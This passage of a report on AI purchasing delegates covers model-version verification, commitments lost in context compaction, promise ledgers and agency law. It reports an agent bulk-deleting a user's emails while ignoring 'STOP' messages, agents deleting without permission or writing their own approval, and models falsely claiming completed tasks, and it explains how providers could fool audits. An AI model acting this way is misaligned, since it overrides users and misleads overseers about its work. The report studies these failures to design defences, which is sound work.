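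Before granting access, the checking software hashes the agent's current tools and compares the result with the certificate. If any tool has changed, it denies access. The hash deliberately excludes conversations and memories because they change constantly. In the sensor purchase, the model update on day 8 would therefore have invalidated the certificate, but the compaction on day 10 would not have done so on its own.

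The tool check is more precise than the model check. Zhou's four-step verification procedure compares the hash of the tools but doesn't compare models. In the prototype, a separate check caught an agent that was using Claude Haiku 4.5 under a certificate for Claude Sonnet 4. A change to a closed-source tool can also go unnoticed, because outsiders can hash only its public description. But even a harmless repair to an open-source tool changes the hash and forces a new approval.

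*Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) mainly addresses operators that depart from what the user approved. Before the delegate acts, the manufacturer signs a receipt with its own key. The receipt lists permitted actions, prohibitions and a time window, and contains a hash of the operator's instructions. The operator's system then adds the receipt to a public log whose past entries nobody can alter without detection.

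A receipt can also include a measurement of the model, which is a single hash of five items joined together:

measurement = SHA-256(model name, version, hash of the system prompt, hash of the runtime settings, hash of the receipt)

SHA-256 is a standard hashing method. The fifth item prevents the operator from reusing the measurement for another customer's receipt. Software repeats the calculation immediately before each action and blocks it if the result differs.

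The measurement covers the model's name and version label but not its weights. The hash would therefore stay the same if a provider changed the weights and kept both labels, but it would change if the provider only relabeled the version, even though the delegate would behave exactly as before.

Nelson divides mismatches into two types. In a *provider update*, the version changed but the operator did not change the model name. In a *malicious substitution*, the model name, system prompt or runtime settings changed. The software always blocks a malicious substitution. For a provider update, the operator chooses the response in advance. The "block" setting treats the update like a malicious substitution, while "reauthorize", the default, halts the delegate until the user approves the new version.

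| What happens on day 8 | Classification | Effect on the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The provider points an alias to a new version | Provider update | Stops, but by default can resume if the manufacturer approves |
| The operator moves from one named snapshot to the next | Malicious substitution | Stops |
| The operator corrects a mistake in its instructions | Malicious substitution | Stops |
| The provider changes the weights but keeps both labels | None | Continues |

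These categories sort changes by who made them, and they treat the more careful operator worse. If an operator pins a snapshot, tests its successor for a week and then switches, the model name changes, so the protocol classifies the switch as malicious. An operator that uses an alias and tests nothing gets the milder label and an easier way to resume. The sample change plan instead let a tested snapshot take over and suspended bargaining when an alias moved to a different model.

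The operator's configuration also sets the choice between "block" and "reauthorize". The receipt can include a reference to this setting, but has no field for the setting itself. A manufacturer that wants the stricter policy therefore has to ask the operator for it, even though the protocol is meant to reduce the manufacturer's reliance on the operator.

The protocol's session controls are also poorly suited to a long mandate. Nelson caps a session at 25 hours, after which the user must authorize the agent again. If a delegate ran continuously for 30 days, the purchasing manager would have to renew its authority 28 times, even if nothing changed. He would have a chance to notice the new model on day 8, but by day 20 he would probably be approving renewals without checking.

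### A fixed identifier with a model label

A credential can identify the delegate and its model separately. *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026) does this for platforms that run many agents under a single OAuth account. Without a credential like this, a seller's system can identify only the platform and can't distinguish the sensor delegate from the operator's other 199 delegates.

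A party called the *attester*, usually the platform, gives each agent an identifier that lasts as long as the agent does. The attester can also state which model the agent uses and, optionally, which version. When the main model changes, the attester must issue fresh evidence before the agent gets any more tokens, but the identifier stays the same.

On day 8 the delegate would keep its name and get a new model label. The manufacturer's own system could then set rules for the new version, for example by letting it submit an order the delegate had already agreed to but rejecting new offers until it passed its tests. A transition envelope needs this kind of information because the monitor has to identify the delegate as the same one and detect that its model has changed.

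The label identifies the operator's main configured model, but a different model may have written a particular message. An operator can send some requests to a fallback or a cheaper model without updating the label. If the delegate fell back to a smaller model for an afternoon and agreed to pay $50 during that time, its credential would still name the larger model.

McGuinness also warns that a token can remain valid after the model it describes has been replaced. Suppose the delegate gets a one-hour token at 9:00 on day 8 and the operator replaces the model at 9:10. For the next 50 minutes, the delegate has a valid token that names the old version. Some servers also renew tokens from stored information without requiring fresh evidence, so a renewed token could still name the old version when the seller accepts on day 12.

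The authorization server can't detect a model change that the attester fails to report, because everything the server receives is properly signed and looks current. McGuinness recommends short-lived tokens and fresh evidence at each renewal, which limit the damage from an honest delay in reporting but don't help if the attester keeps naming the old model.

All six proposals are at an early stage.

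| Proposal | Does it identify the model? | Latest version and status |
|---|---|---|
| Agents as workloads, Kasselman and colleagues | No, unless the operator adds it | Version 03, July 2026. An IETF working group has adopted it and replaced it with a draft under the group's name |
| Workload grant, Carleton | No, unless the platform adds it | Version 00, August 2026. Individual draft, with many sections still unwritten |
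| Mission, McGuinness | No | Version 00, July 2026. Individual draft |
| Capability-bound certificate, Zhou | Yes | Research paper with a prototype |
| Delegation receipt, Nelson | Optionally | Version 10, June 2026. Individual draft that expires on December 15, 2026 unless renewed |
| Agent instance, McGuinness | Optionally | Version 00, July 2026. Individual draft |

Working groups have adopted only one proposal, and it leaves out the model. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop a draft, not that it has approved the contents.

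### Who vouches for the model

A signature proves who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the statement is true. If the operator's platform acts as the attester, "this delegate runs on GPT-6 Astra" is the operator's claim about itself, and McGuinness forbids services that receive it from treating it as independently verified.

An operator can also sign a false statement in good faith. This could have happened to one that bought Gemini 3 Pro through Vercel while Vercel was rerouting those requests. McGuinness's draft also allows a separate company to act as attester. That removes the operator's temptation to lie, but the attester can't see inside the provider's servers either.

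A *trusted execution environment* could provide better evidence. It is a protected area of a processor that isolates a program and signs a measurement of the code loaded there. Zhou considers this the strongest practical evidence that the declared model did the work, but notes that most companies selling access to models don't offer it.

In Nelson's protocol, a trusted environment in protected hardware can calculate the five-part measurement. If that environment is on the operator's server and the model is on OpenAI's, the measurement proves only that the operator's software was set to request a certain model name. To prove which weights produced the $46 offer, the provider would have to run the model inside protected hardware and sign a measurement of the weights.

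Another option is a cryptographic method called a *zero-knowledge proof*, which can show that a particular model produced a particular output without revealing the computation. Zhou estimates that a system that proves the whole computation would take about 120 seconds per interaction. That would be too slow for a live conversation but tolerable for an offer that stays open for ten days. Someone with access to the weights has to produce the proof, so for a closed model it would require the provider's cooperation.

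### Running the model again

In a *replay check*, a checker gives the named model the same input again and compares the answers, without needing special hardware or proofs. This caught one attack in Zhou's tests that the certificates missed. The agent's certificate named the right model, but the agent returned text that an attacker had written. When the checker ran the named model on the stored input, its output had nothing in common with the agent's.

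Zhou also calculates how much a series of successful checks proves. If *n* independent checks all succeed, then with confidence 1 − α the substitute would fail on at most this share of similar inputs:

ε = 1 − α^(1/*n*)

The same formula gives the highest plausible failure rate after a series of tests with no failures. At 99% confidence, the bound is about 9% after 50 successful checks and 2.3% after 200, so a substitute model that behaved differently in 2% of negotiations could pass.

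The bound assumes that the genuine model would pass, and often it wouldn't. Zhou sent the same prompts repeatedly to nine models from seven providers, using the setting that normally makes a model choose its most likely next word. The table shows how closely each model's answers matched its earlier ones, character by character, where 1 means identical.

| Model | Match with itself |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.987 |
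| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.823 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.701 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.617 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.528 |
| Grok 4 | 0.402 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.392 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.225 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.169 |

Different models matched each other at 0.114 on average. If a delegate is supposed to run on Haiku and its answers don't match a replay, something has probably changed, but a poor match is normal for Kimi. The three models that reason before answering (Grok, Gemini and Kimi) are all in the bottom half of the table, which is discouraging because delegates are likely to use such models.

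Even at the best threshold for this score, the rates of rejecting genuine matches and accepting substitutes add up to about 43%. A rule that requires every check to succeed would therefore fail most honest operators. If the genuine model randomly fails one check in ten, it has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 in a row. A usable test would have to allow some failures, so it would need more checks to reach the same bound.

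Providers could make replays more reliable. Zhou cites work by Karvonen and colleagues, who fixed the sampling settings and regenerated more than 98% of a model's tokens exactly. Zhou also cites EigenAI, a system that reproduced every bit of its output on a fixed type of chip. A customer who rents a model usually can't control which chip it runs on.

Replays may be sensitive enough to detect an ordinary update. Zhou trained hidden bad behavior into three small open models, then replayed prompts on the originals. The detection rate was at least 90% in all 357 test setups, because the extra training also changed the models' normal answers. But the size of a change in wording doesn't show how much the bargaining has changed. "We can offer $46" and "We can offer $50" are nearly identical character by character, but the second costs the manufacturer $4,000.

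A replay check also needs a trustworthy copy of the old model. Once Anthropic retires Claude Opus 4.5, an ordinary customer won't be able to replay an offer it made. And if the checker uses the same provider for the replay, that provider could serve the same substitute both times, and the answers would match. The check can therefore expose an operator that swapped models, but it's a poor test of whether the provider did.

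### Auditing the provider

Chauvin and colleagues tested providers from the outside every hour and found dozens of likely changes behind model names that stayed the same. Their method detects only changes from one hour to the next, so it would miss a service that had supplied the wrong model from the beginning.

To show that a provider is serving something other than the model it names, an auditor needs a reference copy to compare with the service. For an open model, the auditor can download the published weights and run them. For a closed model, only the provider has a reference copy, so an outsider can notice a change but usually can't tell what the provider is running now.

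A difference doesn't establish bad faith either. The provider may have compressed the model to save memory, changed its serving software or introduced a bug like the ones that affected Claude in 2025. Vercel substituted a model deliberately, but did so to keep customers' apps working. The monitoring results therefore don't measure the rate of fraud. Deliberate substitution could be much less common than the changes detected or, at providers that hide their models' probabilities, more common.

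A dishonest provider could also evade an audit by recognizing the test requests. Chauvin and colleagues always sent the same single letter, so a provider could send that request to the correct model and answer other requests with a cheaper one. An operator could make this harder by mixing its checks with real traffic, for instance by occasionally resending an old message from a completed sensor negotiation.

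The most realistic arrangement for the manufacturer is probably a contract that requires the operator to record the model name and version the provider reports for each message, backed by occasional replays. This would expose an operator that quietly switched to a cheaper model, but the manufacturer would still have to trust the provider about the weights.

### What the seller should see

The manufacturer has good reasons to want the full record of versions, test results and harness changes, but sharing that record with the seller could cost the manufacturer money. A seller that knows exactly which model version it faces can rent that version, rehearse the negotiation a few hundred times and find out which arguments make the model concede. In Anthropic's Project Deal, buyers with the smaller model paid $2.45 more per item, so a seller that recognized a weak model might also hold out for longer.

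The permissions in a credential can reveal more than the model's name does. Tokens issued under a McGuinness Mission contain the permissions they grant, so the service that receives one can enforce them. If the manufacturer included its $50 limit in a token for the seller's ordering system, the seller could read the limit and refuse to go lower. The design allows a token to contain only some of the permissions, so the manufacturer could enforce the price limit on its own systems and give the seller a token that permits orders for this sensor.

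Stable identifiers also reduce privacy. Every service that receives a Mission's tokens receives the same identifier, which McGuinness intended so that auditors could connect all the activity under one approval. But five competing sellers could also compare their records and discover that they were bidding for the same order. The Agent Instance draft has a similar problem, since a delegate keeps the same identifier everywhere for as long as it exists. McGuinness recommends giving each task its own agent instance, and lets the server withhold the model label from services that don't need it.

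If a seller does have a reason to care about the model, the more private version of Zhou's certificate lets the delegate prove that its model is on an agreed list without revealing which one it is. The proof takes about 15 milliseconds to create and 14 to check. An ordinary certificate check takes a tenth of a millisecond, but the difference would not be noticeable in a ten-day negotiation. The proof is still only as reliable as the party that issued the certificate.

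Most sellers need to know only which company the delegate acts for, whether it may make this kind of deal, and whether that authority is still in force. The version matters to a seller mainly when the contract names one or when the seller suspects that a rival controls the model. Otherwise, checking the version is the job of the manufacturer and the operator, and a seller that does it may refuse a valid order because of an update they both approved.

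The version may matter to everyone if a dispute arises later. Zhou proposes a shared record in which both sides sign a hash of each message when they exchange it, along with a reference to the certificate in use. The seller would learn nothing about the model from the hash on day 5. If the manufacturer later denied making the $46 offer, either side could produce the original message and show that it matched the signed hash. The manufacturer could also disclose the certificate if the model turned out to be relevant.

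## Whether the successor knows what its predecessor promised

A signed copy of the $46 offer could settle an argument afterwards, but it doesn't help on day 12 if the delegate never looks at it. When the seller writes to accept, the new version is working from a summary that doesn't mention the offer, so it replies that it has no record of one or asks whether the seller could do $43. Either reply breaks the manufacturer's promise, though nobody there decided to break it.

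### Where a promise gets lost

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) distinguishes four places where a harness keeps an agent's information. The working context is the text the model receives with each request. The session history is the full transcript of one run, and persistent memory holds notes that carry over between runs. The environment is whatever the agent acts on, which for the sensor delegate includes the mailbox and the purchasing system. A promise stored outside the working context cannot affect the delegate's messages until the harness or the model fetches it.

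After compaction, the full messages may still be in the session history, but if the summary omits an offer, nothing prompts the model to search for it. A new session usually starts with even less, only the standing instructions and whatever notes the harness retrieves from memory. If the delegate saved no note about the $46 offer on day 5, a new session on day 12 will start without it.

A handover to a new model can preserve the full transcript. But if the new model has a smaller context window (the most text it can take in at once), the harness may have to compact the transcript to make the switch.

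A successor may also make poor use of another model's notes. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write the summaries while other models tried to reproduce research papers. Claude Opus 4.6 did about as well with Haiku's summaries as with its own, but GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43, and GPT-5.3-Codex's from 0.38 to 0.18. The test covered only three papers. Haiku is also a small model from a different company than the two GPT models, so either difference could explain the drop.

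The delegate carries on because it can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that a rule is needed only to continue it correctly. If so, the instruction "Get the best price for 1,000 sensors" would probably stay in the summary, but the delegate's offer to one seller might not, because the delegate can go on buying sensors without knowing about it.

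### The deleted inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, to suggest which emails in her inbox to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." In the post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explains that this had worked well on a toy inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction.

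The agent began deleting emails in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows her writing "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03 while it kept issuing commands. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, a machine-written incident summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails.

Compaction explains why her earlier trial gave no warning, since the toy inbox was presumably too small to trigger it. An operator that tests a new version on short simulated negotiations could miss the same problem. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent also ignored her new messages.

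*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026) recreated the case with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, and a mailbox of 460 emails. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, a scripted user wrote something like "Keep going", and the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 of 100 sessions. The sessions started from 20 summaries, and only five of these kept the instruction. In 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions, the summary had lost it.

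Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number to 13. In one of those sessions, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. So a reminder helps a lot, but forgetting explains only part of the problem.

### How much survives compaction

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 instructions, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf". They inserted each one into long chats and agent transcripts, had several systems compact the result, and checked whether the summary still contained the instruction. On average, 17% of the instructions survived, though GPT-5.4 mini's rate ranged from 6.7% to 98% depending on the setting. Instructions survived more often in short histories and, usually, when they came near the end. By day 10, an offer made on day 5 could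 be far from the end of the history.

Storing the instructions separately worked much better. A small model read each user message as it arrived and copied any lasting instruction into a list, which the harness attached to the summary after compaction. The list captured 90% to 95% of the instructions. On follow-up questions with two possible answers, 93% to 96% of answers complied, up from about 54%, which is close to guessing.

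That list would have kept the manufacturer's $50 limit but not the $46 offer. The small model extracts instructions only from the user's messages, and the delegate wrote the offer itself. A delegate therefore needs a separate record of what it has told other people.

Salle and colleagues found losses in stronger models too. In one of their benchmarks, an agent must rebuild a program under three rules against cheating: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing from the first summary and 1.93 from the tenth, even though the model writing the summaries was instructed to include constraints that should persist. It writes each summary from the previous one, so a dropped rule is unlikely to return.

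Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules on average, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Part of the rise over time may therefore reflect which models compacted most often.

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did their tasks about equally well no matter how early the harness compacted their history. The goal never changed, and they could reread their work in files. An operator who checked only whether the delegate still bought sensors at good prices would also see nothing wrong.

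Real users' instructions did better than the rules in that benchmark. In 44 coding sessions, 81% of 269 user constraints survived the next compaction. The agents' summaries lost only 6% of the requirements about what to build, but 36% of the instructions about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The promise to the seller is more like an instruction to leave something alone, because the purchase can go ahead without it. However, a copy of the promise remains in the sent mail, which helps if the delegate knows to look there.

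### Notes that lose their limits

The successor's memory can also contain a promise that nobody made. Some harnesses merge an agent's past conversations into short notes for later sessions. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *When Memory Becomes Authority* that merging can preserve a claim but lose the limits on how the agent may use it. Suppose the delegate asks a second seller on day 6 whether $48 might buy faster delivery. If the merged note reads "$48 with fast delivery", the successor could mistake the question for an agreement.

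Zhan and colleagues wrote 350 pairs of histories. In one history, the user stated a fact or decision directly, and in the other, the same statement came from a source that couldn't authorize the later action, such as an outside report or the assistant's own suggestion. They tested seven ways of writing memories on each of seven models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorized statements became notes that looked authorized, and in the remaining one the model kept none of those statements. On average, 18% of the unauthorized statements looked authorized in the notes, 8% were kept without looking authorized, and 74% were dropped.

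When agents worked from notes that no longer showed their source, they took the action in 50.3% of the cases where they shouldn't have and 49.4% of the cases where they should have, so they effectively couldn't tell the two apart. Correctly labeling each note's authority cut the rate of wrong actions to 5.8% and slightly increased the rate of right ones.

In a complete system that assigned the labels automatically, wrong actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, while correct actions rose only from 139 to 140. The number of correct actions was limited partly because the notes often omitted the necessary fact, which a label can't restore.

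### Promises the delegate could never keep

An agent may be unable to keep a promise even if it remembers making it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) calls a promise empty if the agent has no way to carry it out, given its tools and how it runs. An agent that runs only when somebody writes to it can't keep the promise "I'll remind you tomorrow". A promise is also empty if it requires a tool the agent lacks or depends on a person the agent can't instruct. The sensor delegate would make an empty promise if it told the seller that an engineer would call on Monday but had no way to ask one.

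Tang and colleagues sent 293 requests for reminders, callbacks and similar help to four small open models. With no tools and no explanation of when they would run, the models failed in 45.9% of responses, mostly by making an empty promise and sometimes by claiming to have done something they hadn't. The automated judge was somewhat too strict, but the rate was still at least 31.5% after the researchers allowed for that. GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of responses, although it was judging its own work. It usually explained what it couldn't do.

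With a scheduling tool, the small models' failure rate fell to 14.8%. Some failures remained because a model promised a reminder and never called the tool. The table shows the effect of three remedies on the small models, in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Feasible requests refused, with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
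| Also tell it to use the right tool or decline | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite bad ones | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Checking replies suits a purchasing delegate best because it can stop an empty promise before the seller reads it. Rewriting the reply makes it more honest but doesn't set the reminder.

This check considers only the tools the delegate has when it makes a promise, so it would miss a related problem that a later update can cause. If the delegate promised on day 5 to confirm a delivery address on day 14, and the operator removed its scheduler on day 8, the delegate had the tool it needed when it made the promise but no longer has it. Before changing the tools, the operator should compare the new set with the promises still open.

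### Who can release the delegate from a promise

A successor that finds an open promise has to know who can cancel it. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives that power to the creditor, the person the agent owes the promise to, and to anyone authorized by the creditor or the operator's policy, but not to someone who merely has a higher rank.

One study tested six models in a simulated workplace chat. An assistant promises Alice, for example, that it will book a room once the agenda is final. Then Alice, a colleague, her manager or a bot cancels. With no policy in their instructions, the smaller models often kept a promise even after the person they had made it to released them from it. Qwen3.5-9B still acted in 69% of runs in which that person cancelled directly. It typically acknowledged the cancellation, then booked the room a few turns later.

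Larger models tended to make the opposite mistake. When a colleague with no authority over the promise cancelled it, Qwen3.8-27B dropped it in 89% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83%. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel largely fixed this, but it didn't stop the smaller models from carrying out cancelled promises. Most models also obeyed a bystander who told them to go ahead after the creditor had cancelled.

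The manufacturer's $46 offer is a promise to the seller. If a clerk in the seller's warehouse writes on day 9 that the sensors are no longer available, the delegate should check with the person who received the offer. An engineer at the manufacturer who writes "we don't need those any more" can't release the manufacturer from its own promise. The manufacturer might be able to withdraw the offer, but whether it can is a legal question, and someone with authority must decide whether to do so.

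### A ledger entry for the $46 offer

*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) defines a commitment between software agents by who owes it (the debtor), to whom (the creditor), what the debtor must bring about, and the group whose rules apply. The sensor delegate's commitments are the offers, promises and agreements a seller may rely on.

Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, use a form that suits an offer:

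C(debtor, creditor, condition, promised result)

The debtor commits to the creditor to bring about the result if the condition holds. The delegate's offer becomes

C(manufacturer, seller, seller accepts by day 15, manufacturer buys 1,000 sensors at $46 each)

A commitment passes through a series of states, so that software can determine what anyone still owes.

| State | What it means for the offer |
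|---|---|
| Conditional | The offer is open and the seller hasn't accepted |
| Detached | The seller has accepted, so the manufacturer owes the purchase |
| Satisfied | The manufacturer has bought the sensors |
| Expired | Day 15 has passed without an acceptance |
| Terminated | The seller released the manufacturer, or the manufacturer withdrew before acceptance |
| Violated | The manufacturer backed out after acceptance |

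A commitment can also be pending, which means that somebody has suspended it. *Tosca* (2017) sets deadlines for both payment and shipping in a similar purchase. The merchant's quote expires if the customer doesn't pay in time, and the merchant violates the commitment by not shipping in time after payment. Nobody is at fault when a quote expires, so the successor needs to know which deadline has passed.

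Other systems treat an offer as less than a commitment. *Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) has an "open offer" state before a contract becomes active. In *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a proposal becomes binding only when the other party accepts the same version. Under that rule, if the seller "accepts" $46 but adds a delivery fee, the software could not record an agreement. Having an entry from day 5 onward matters more than what the entry is called.

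The whole entry could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor | The manufacturer |
| Creditor | The seller |
| Condition | The seller accepts these terms in writing by the end of day 15 |
| Promised result | The manufacturer buys 1,000 sensors at $46 each |
| State | Conditional since day 5 |
| Evidence | The exact message of day 5 |
| Author | The delegate, with its model version and grant |
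| Who can release it | The seller's sales manager |
| Who can decide to withdraw it | The manufacturer's purchasing manager, if the law allows it |
| Reserved | 1,000 sensors and $46,000 |

The debtor is the manufacturer, and the model version appears only as part of the history. Singh's account supports this. Whether a debtor has met a commitment depends on what happens in the world, not in an agent's mind, so forgetting the offer doesn't discharge it. A named group, such as a company, also keeps its identity when its members change.

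If the ledger named the model version as debtor, someone would have to transfer every open promise at each update. Singh's scheme allows such transfers but keeps the original debtor ultimately responsible (Singh, 2019, in *Service-Oriented Computing*). The seller would then have a claim against a retired model with no money.

The reservation prevents the successor from spending the budget elsewhere on day 9 and having nothing left to pay the seller who accepts on day 12. But it also prevents the delegate from making a second firm offer for 1,000 sensors until day 15. The delegate can still ask other sellers for quotes, and a shorter deadline on the first offer would tie up the budget for less time.

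### What the successor should read first

Before it writes to any seller, the successor needs:

1. the current grant, including any limit that has changed since day 1
2. every ledger entry that is conditional, detached or pending
3. the original messages behind those entries
4. anything that has arrived or gone out since the last ledger update, including orders waiting in a queue

The harness should load this material itself and reload it after every compaction. Leaving the model to look things up is risky, since Claude Sonnet 5.5 often ignored the status tool in Santos-Grueiro's tests. The operator could also ask the successor to list its open offers, then check that list against the ledger before letting it send anything.

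Sometimes these records will disagree. Suppose the manufacturer lowers the limit to $45 on day 9. The $46 offer is now above the limit, but the delegate made it when the limit was $50. The successor should make no new offers above $45 and ask the purchasing manager what to do about the old one, mentioning that the seller can accept it until day 15. It shouldn't withdraw the offer on its own or treat it as void.

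If the seller refers to an offer that isn't in the ledger, the successor should search the sent mail and tell the seller that it is checking. It shouldn't deny the offer, because it doesn't yet know whether one was made. If the ledger lists $46 but the message sent to the seller lists $47, a person should decide what to do before the delegate replies, because the seller has seen only the message. Whether the manufacturer is legally bound by an offer its delegate forgot is a separate question. Because the manufacturer might benefit from a forgotten offer, the ledger should be kept where neither the delegate nor the purchasing manager can delete an entry without anyone noticing.

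### How a ledger fails

The delegate can make an offer and never record it. In tests by Tang and colleagues, 10.4% of responses from small models with a memory tool contained a false claim to have saved something or done some other task. The gateway that checks the sensor delegate's outgoing offers could create the entry itself and refuse to send any offer without one. That works well for a price and a quantity, but the gateway would be more likely to miss a sentence like "we'll come back to you before we buy from anyone else".

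False entries are harder to prevent. Wei and colleagues let five of the models they tested keep their own ledgers, and most of the five almost stopped carrying out cancelled promises. Qwen3.5-9B's rate fell from 67% to 6%, and GPT-6 Luna's from 21% to zero. But without a policy on who may cancel a promise, the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42% to 85% of runs. They then acted on those entries and dropped more promises than before.

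Given both the ledger and the policy, GPT-6 Luna made no such false entries and handled 83% of cases correctly, compared with 49% when given only the policy. Llama 3.1 8B still made false entries in 68% of runs.

Restricting who can edit the ledger would help. In *MechMath Agent Team* (2026), which describes a group of agents for mathematical research, only the coordinating agent can change the shared task list. *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* also requires evidence for status changes. The sensor delegate could propose marking the offer as released, and the gateway could accept the change only if a message from the seller's sales manager is attached.

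Even a correct entry doesn't help if the model misreads or ignores it. Llama recorded 97% of the valid cancellations but still carried out 24% of the cancelled promises. An incomplete entry can be worse than none. The share of cancelled promises that Gemma 4 12B carried out rose from 53% to 74% when it was given a list that showed whom it owed a promise but not whether that person had since cancelled.

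The gateway can block an order that would use up the reserved sensors, but it can't easily stop the delegate from telling the seller that there was never an offer. The sample change plan already tests for this, but at least some of its simulated negotiations would have to be long enough to trigger compaction.

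## Whether the principal is bound by an earlier version's offers

If the new version tells the seller on day 12 that there was never a $46 offer, the manufacturer may still have to buy the sensors. The offer was the manufacturer's own promise, which the delegate only communicated, so replacing the model doesn't end it. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, actual authority depends on what the agent could reasonably believe "at the time of taking action". On day 5 the delegate had authority to offer $46, because its limit was $50. The $46 offer would still stand if that authority ended on day 8, though the new version couldn't make any more promises for the manufacturer.

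UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that drafts model rules for private law, makes a similar distinction. Its agency rules cover the effects on the other party to the deal and leave the rights between principal and agent to their agreement and the law governing it.

### From offer to contract

Until the seller accepts, the manufacturer can usually withdraw the offer by telling the seller. Forgetting the offer doesn't withdraw it, because the compaction on day 10 sends the seller nothing. But the new version could withdraw it by accident. If it writes "We can pay $43" on day 11, the seller might reasonably conclude that this offer replaces the one for $46.

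Once the seller accepts on day 12, the two companies have a contract, and the delegate can't undo it by denying the offer. If the manufacturer refuses to pay and the seller has to sell the sensors elsewhere for $43, the manufacturer would typically owe the $3,000 difference and perhaps some costs.

The delegate also told the seller that the offer was open until day 15. Whether the manufacturer could still withdraw it on day 9 depends on which law governs the sale.

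| Law | Can the manufacturer withdraw on day 9? |
|---|---|
| English law | Yes, unless the seller gave something in return for the promise to wait |
| US law on sales of goods | Yes, unless the seller gave something in return or the offer meets the conditions for a "firm offer" |
| German law | No, unless the manufacturer reserved the right to withdraw |
| UN convention on international sales | Probably not, because the delegate named a fixed date |

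An option is a promise to keep an offer open in return for something. For example, the seller might have agreed to set aside 1,000 sensors until day 15.

The US rule on firm offers is section 2-205 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that states enact with some variations. In the D.C. Code version, a merchant that makes an offer in a signed record, with an assurance that it will hold the offer open, can't withdraw it during the stated time, up to three months. The manufacturer is almost certainly a merchant, since it is buying for its business.

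Whether an offer is firm then depends largely on the delegate's wording. "We will hold this offer open until day 15" is an assurance, but "This offer is open until day 15" could be just a deadline for accepting. An operator that wants to avoid firm offers can tell the delegate to add to each offer that the manufacturer may withdraw it at any time before acceptance.

Under the official comment, initials beside the clause or a memo on company letterhead can take the place of a formal signature, so an email with the manufacturer's name at the bottom would probably be enough, but a voice agent's spoken promise would not. If the assurance is on a form the seller supplied, the manufacturer must sign that clause separately, which protects a delegate that fills in a seller's web form without noticing the small print. New York's version required a "signed writing" until June 3, 2026 and now requires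 a "signed record", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. Uniform Commercial Code Law Section 2-205*. This change makes it harder to argue that an email doesn't count.

The UN convention covers many sales between businesses in different countries. Under Article 16, reproduced in Unilex's *Selected Bibliography by Article*, a withdrawal must reach the other side before that side sends its acceptance. The offeror can't withdraw at all if the offer indicates that it is irrevocable, for example by stating a fixed time for acceptance, or if the other side reasonably relied on it as irrevocable. A seller that turned away other buyers could use the second exception. According to Sono (1988), common-law lawyers saw these exceptions as a version of their own rule protecting people who rely on a promise. Lawyers still disagree about whether stating a fixed time always makes an offer irrevocable or only creates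 a presumption that it is.

### When the delegate only appears to have authority

The new version might also make a promise after its authority has ended. Suppose a key-person clause suspends the grant on day 8, but the manufacturer's gateway fails to block the delegate. On day 9 the delegate raises its offer to $48, and the seller accepts. The delegate had no actual authority, but the manufacturer may still have to pay because of *apparent authority*, which exists when the seller reasonably believes that the delegate can act for the manufacturer and that belief traces to something the manufacturer said or did.

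A delegate can't create apparent authority by vouching for itself. The Ninth Circuit's *Apparent Agency*, a model jury instruction, requires proof that the principal caused the other party to believe the delegate had authority, and that the other party was harmed by reasonably relying on that belief. The manufacturer could cause the belief by giving the delegate a company email address, or by paying for the delegate's earlier orders from the same seller. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* applies the same test to customer-service chatbots, based on what the business led customers to believe and not on the script it gave the chatbot.

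Judges developed these rules for human agents. The law firm Pinsent Masons expects them to govern contracts that AI agents make under English law, even though an AI system has no legal personality. In the United States, statutes that attribute a program's acts to its user may lead to the same result.

Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority lasts until the seller can no longer reasonably believe that the delegate has actual authority, even if the manufacturer has already ended that authority. UNIDROIT's *Principles of International Commercial Contracts* (2016) similarly provide that the end of an agent's authority does not affect a third party who neither knew nor ought to have known about it.

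### What a notice would have to tell the seller

Suppose the manufacturer writes to the seller on day 8, "Our purchasing assistant now runs on a newer model." The seller would probably assume that the assistant could still buy things, since companies update software all the time. Adding that the assistant's behavior may change wouldn't help much, because a change in behavior isn't a loss of authority. A notice that would end apparent authority might read:

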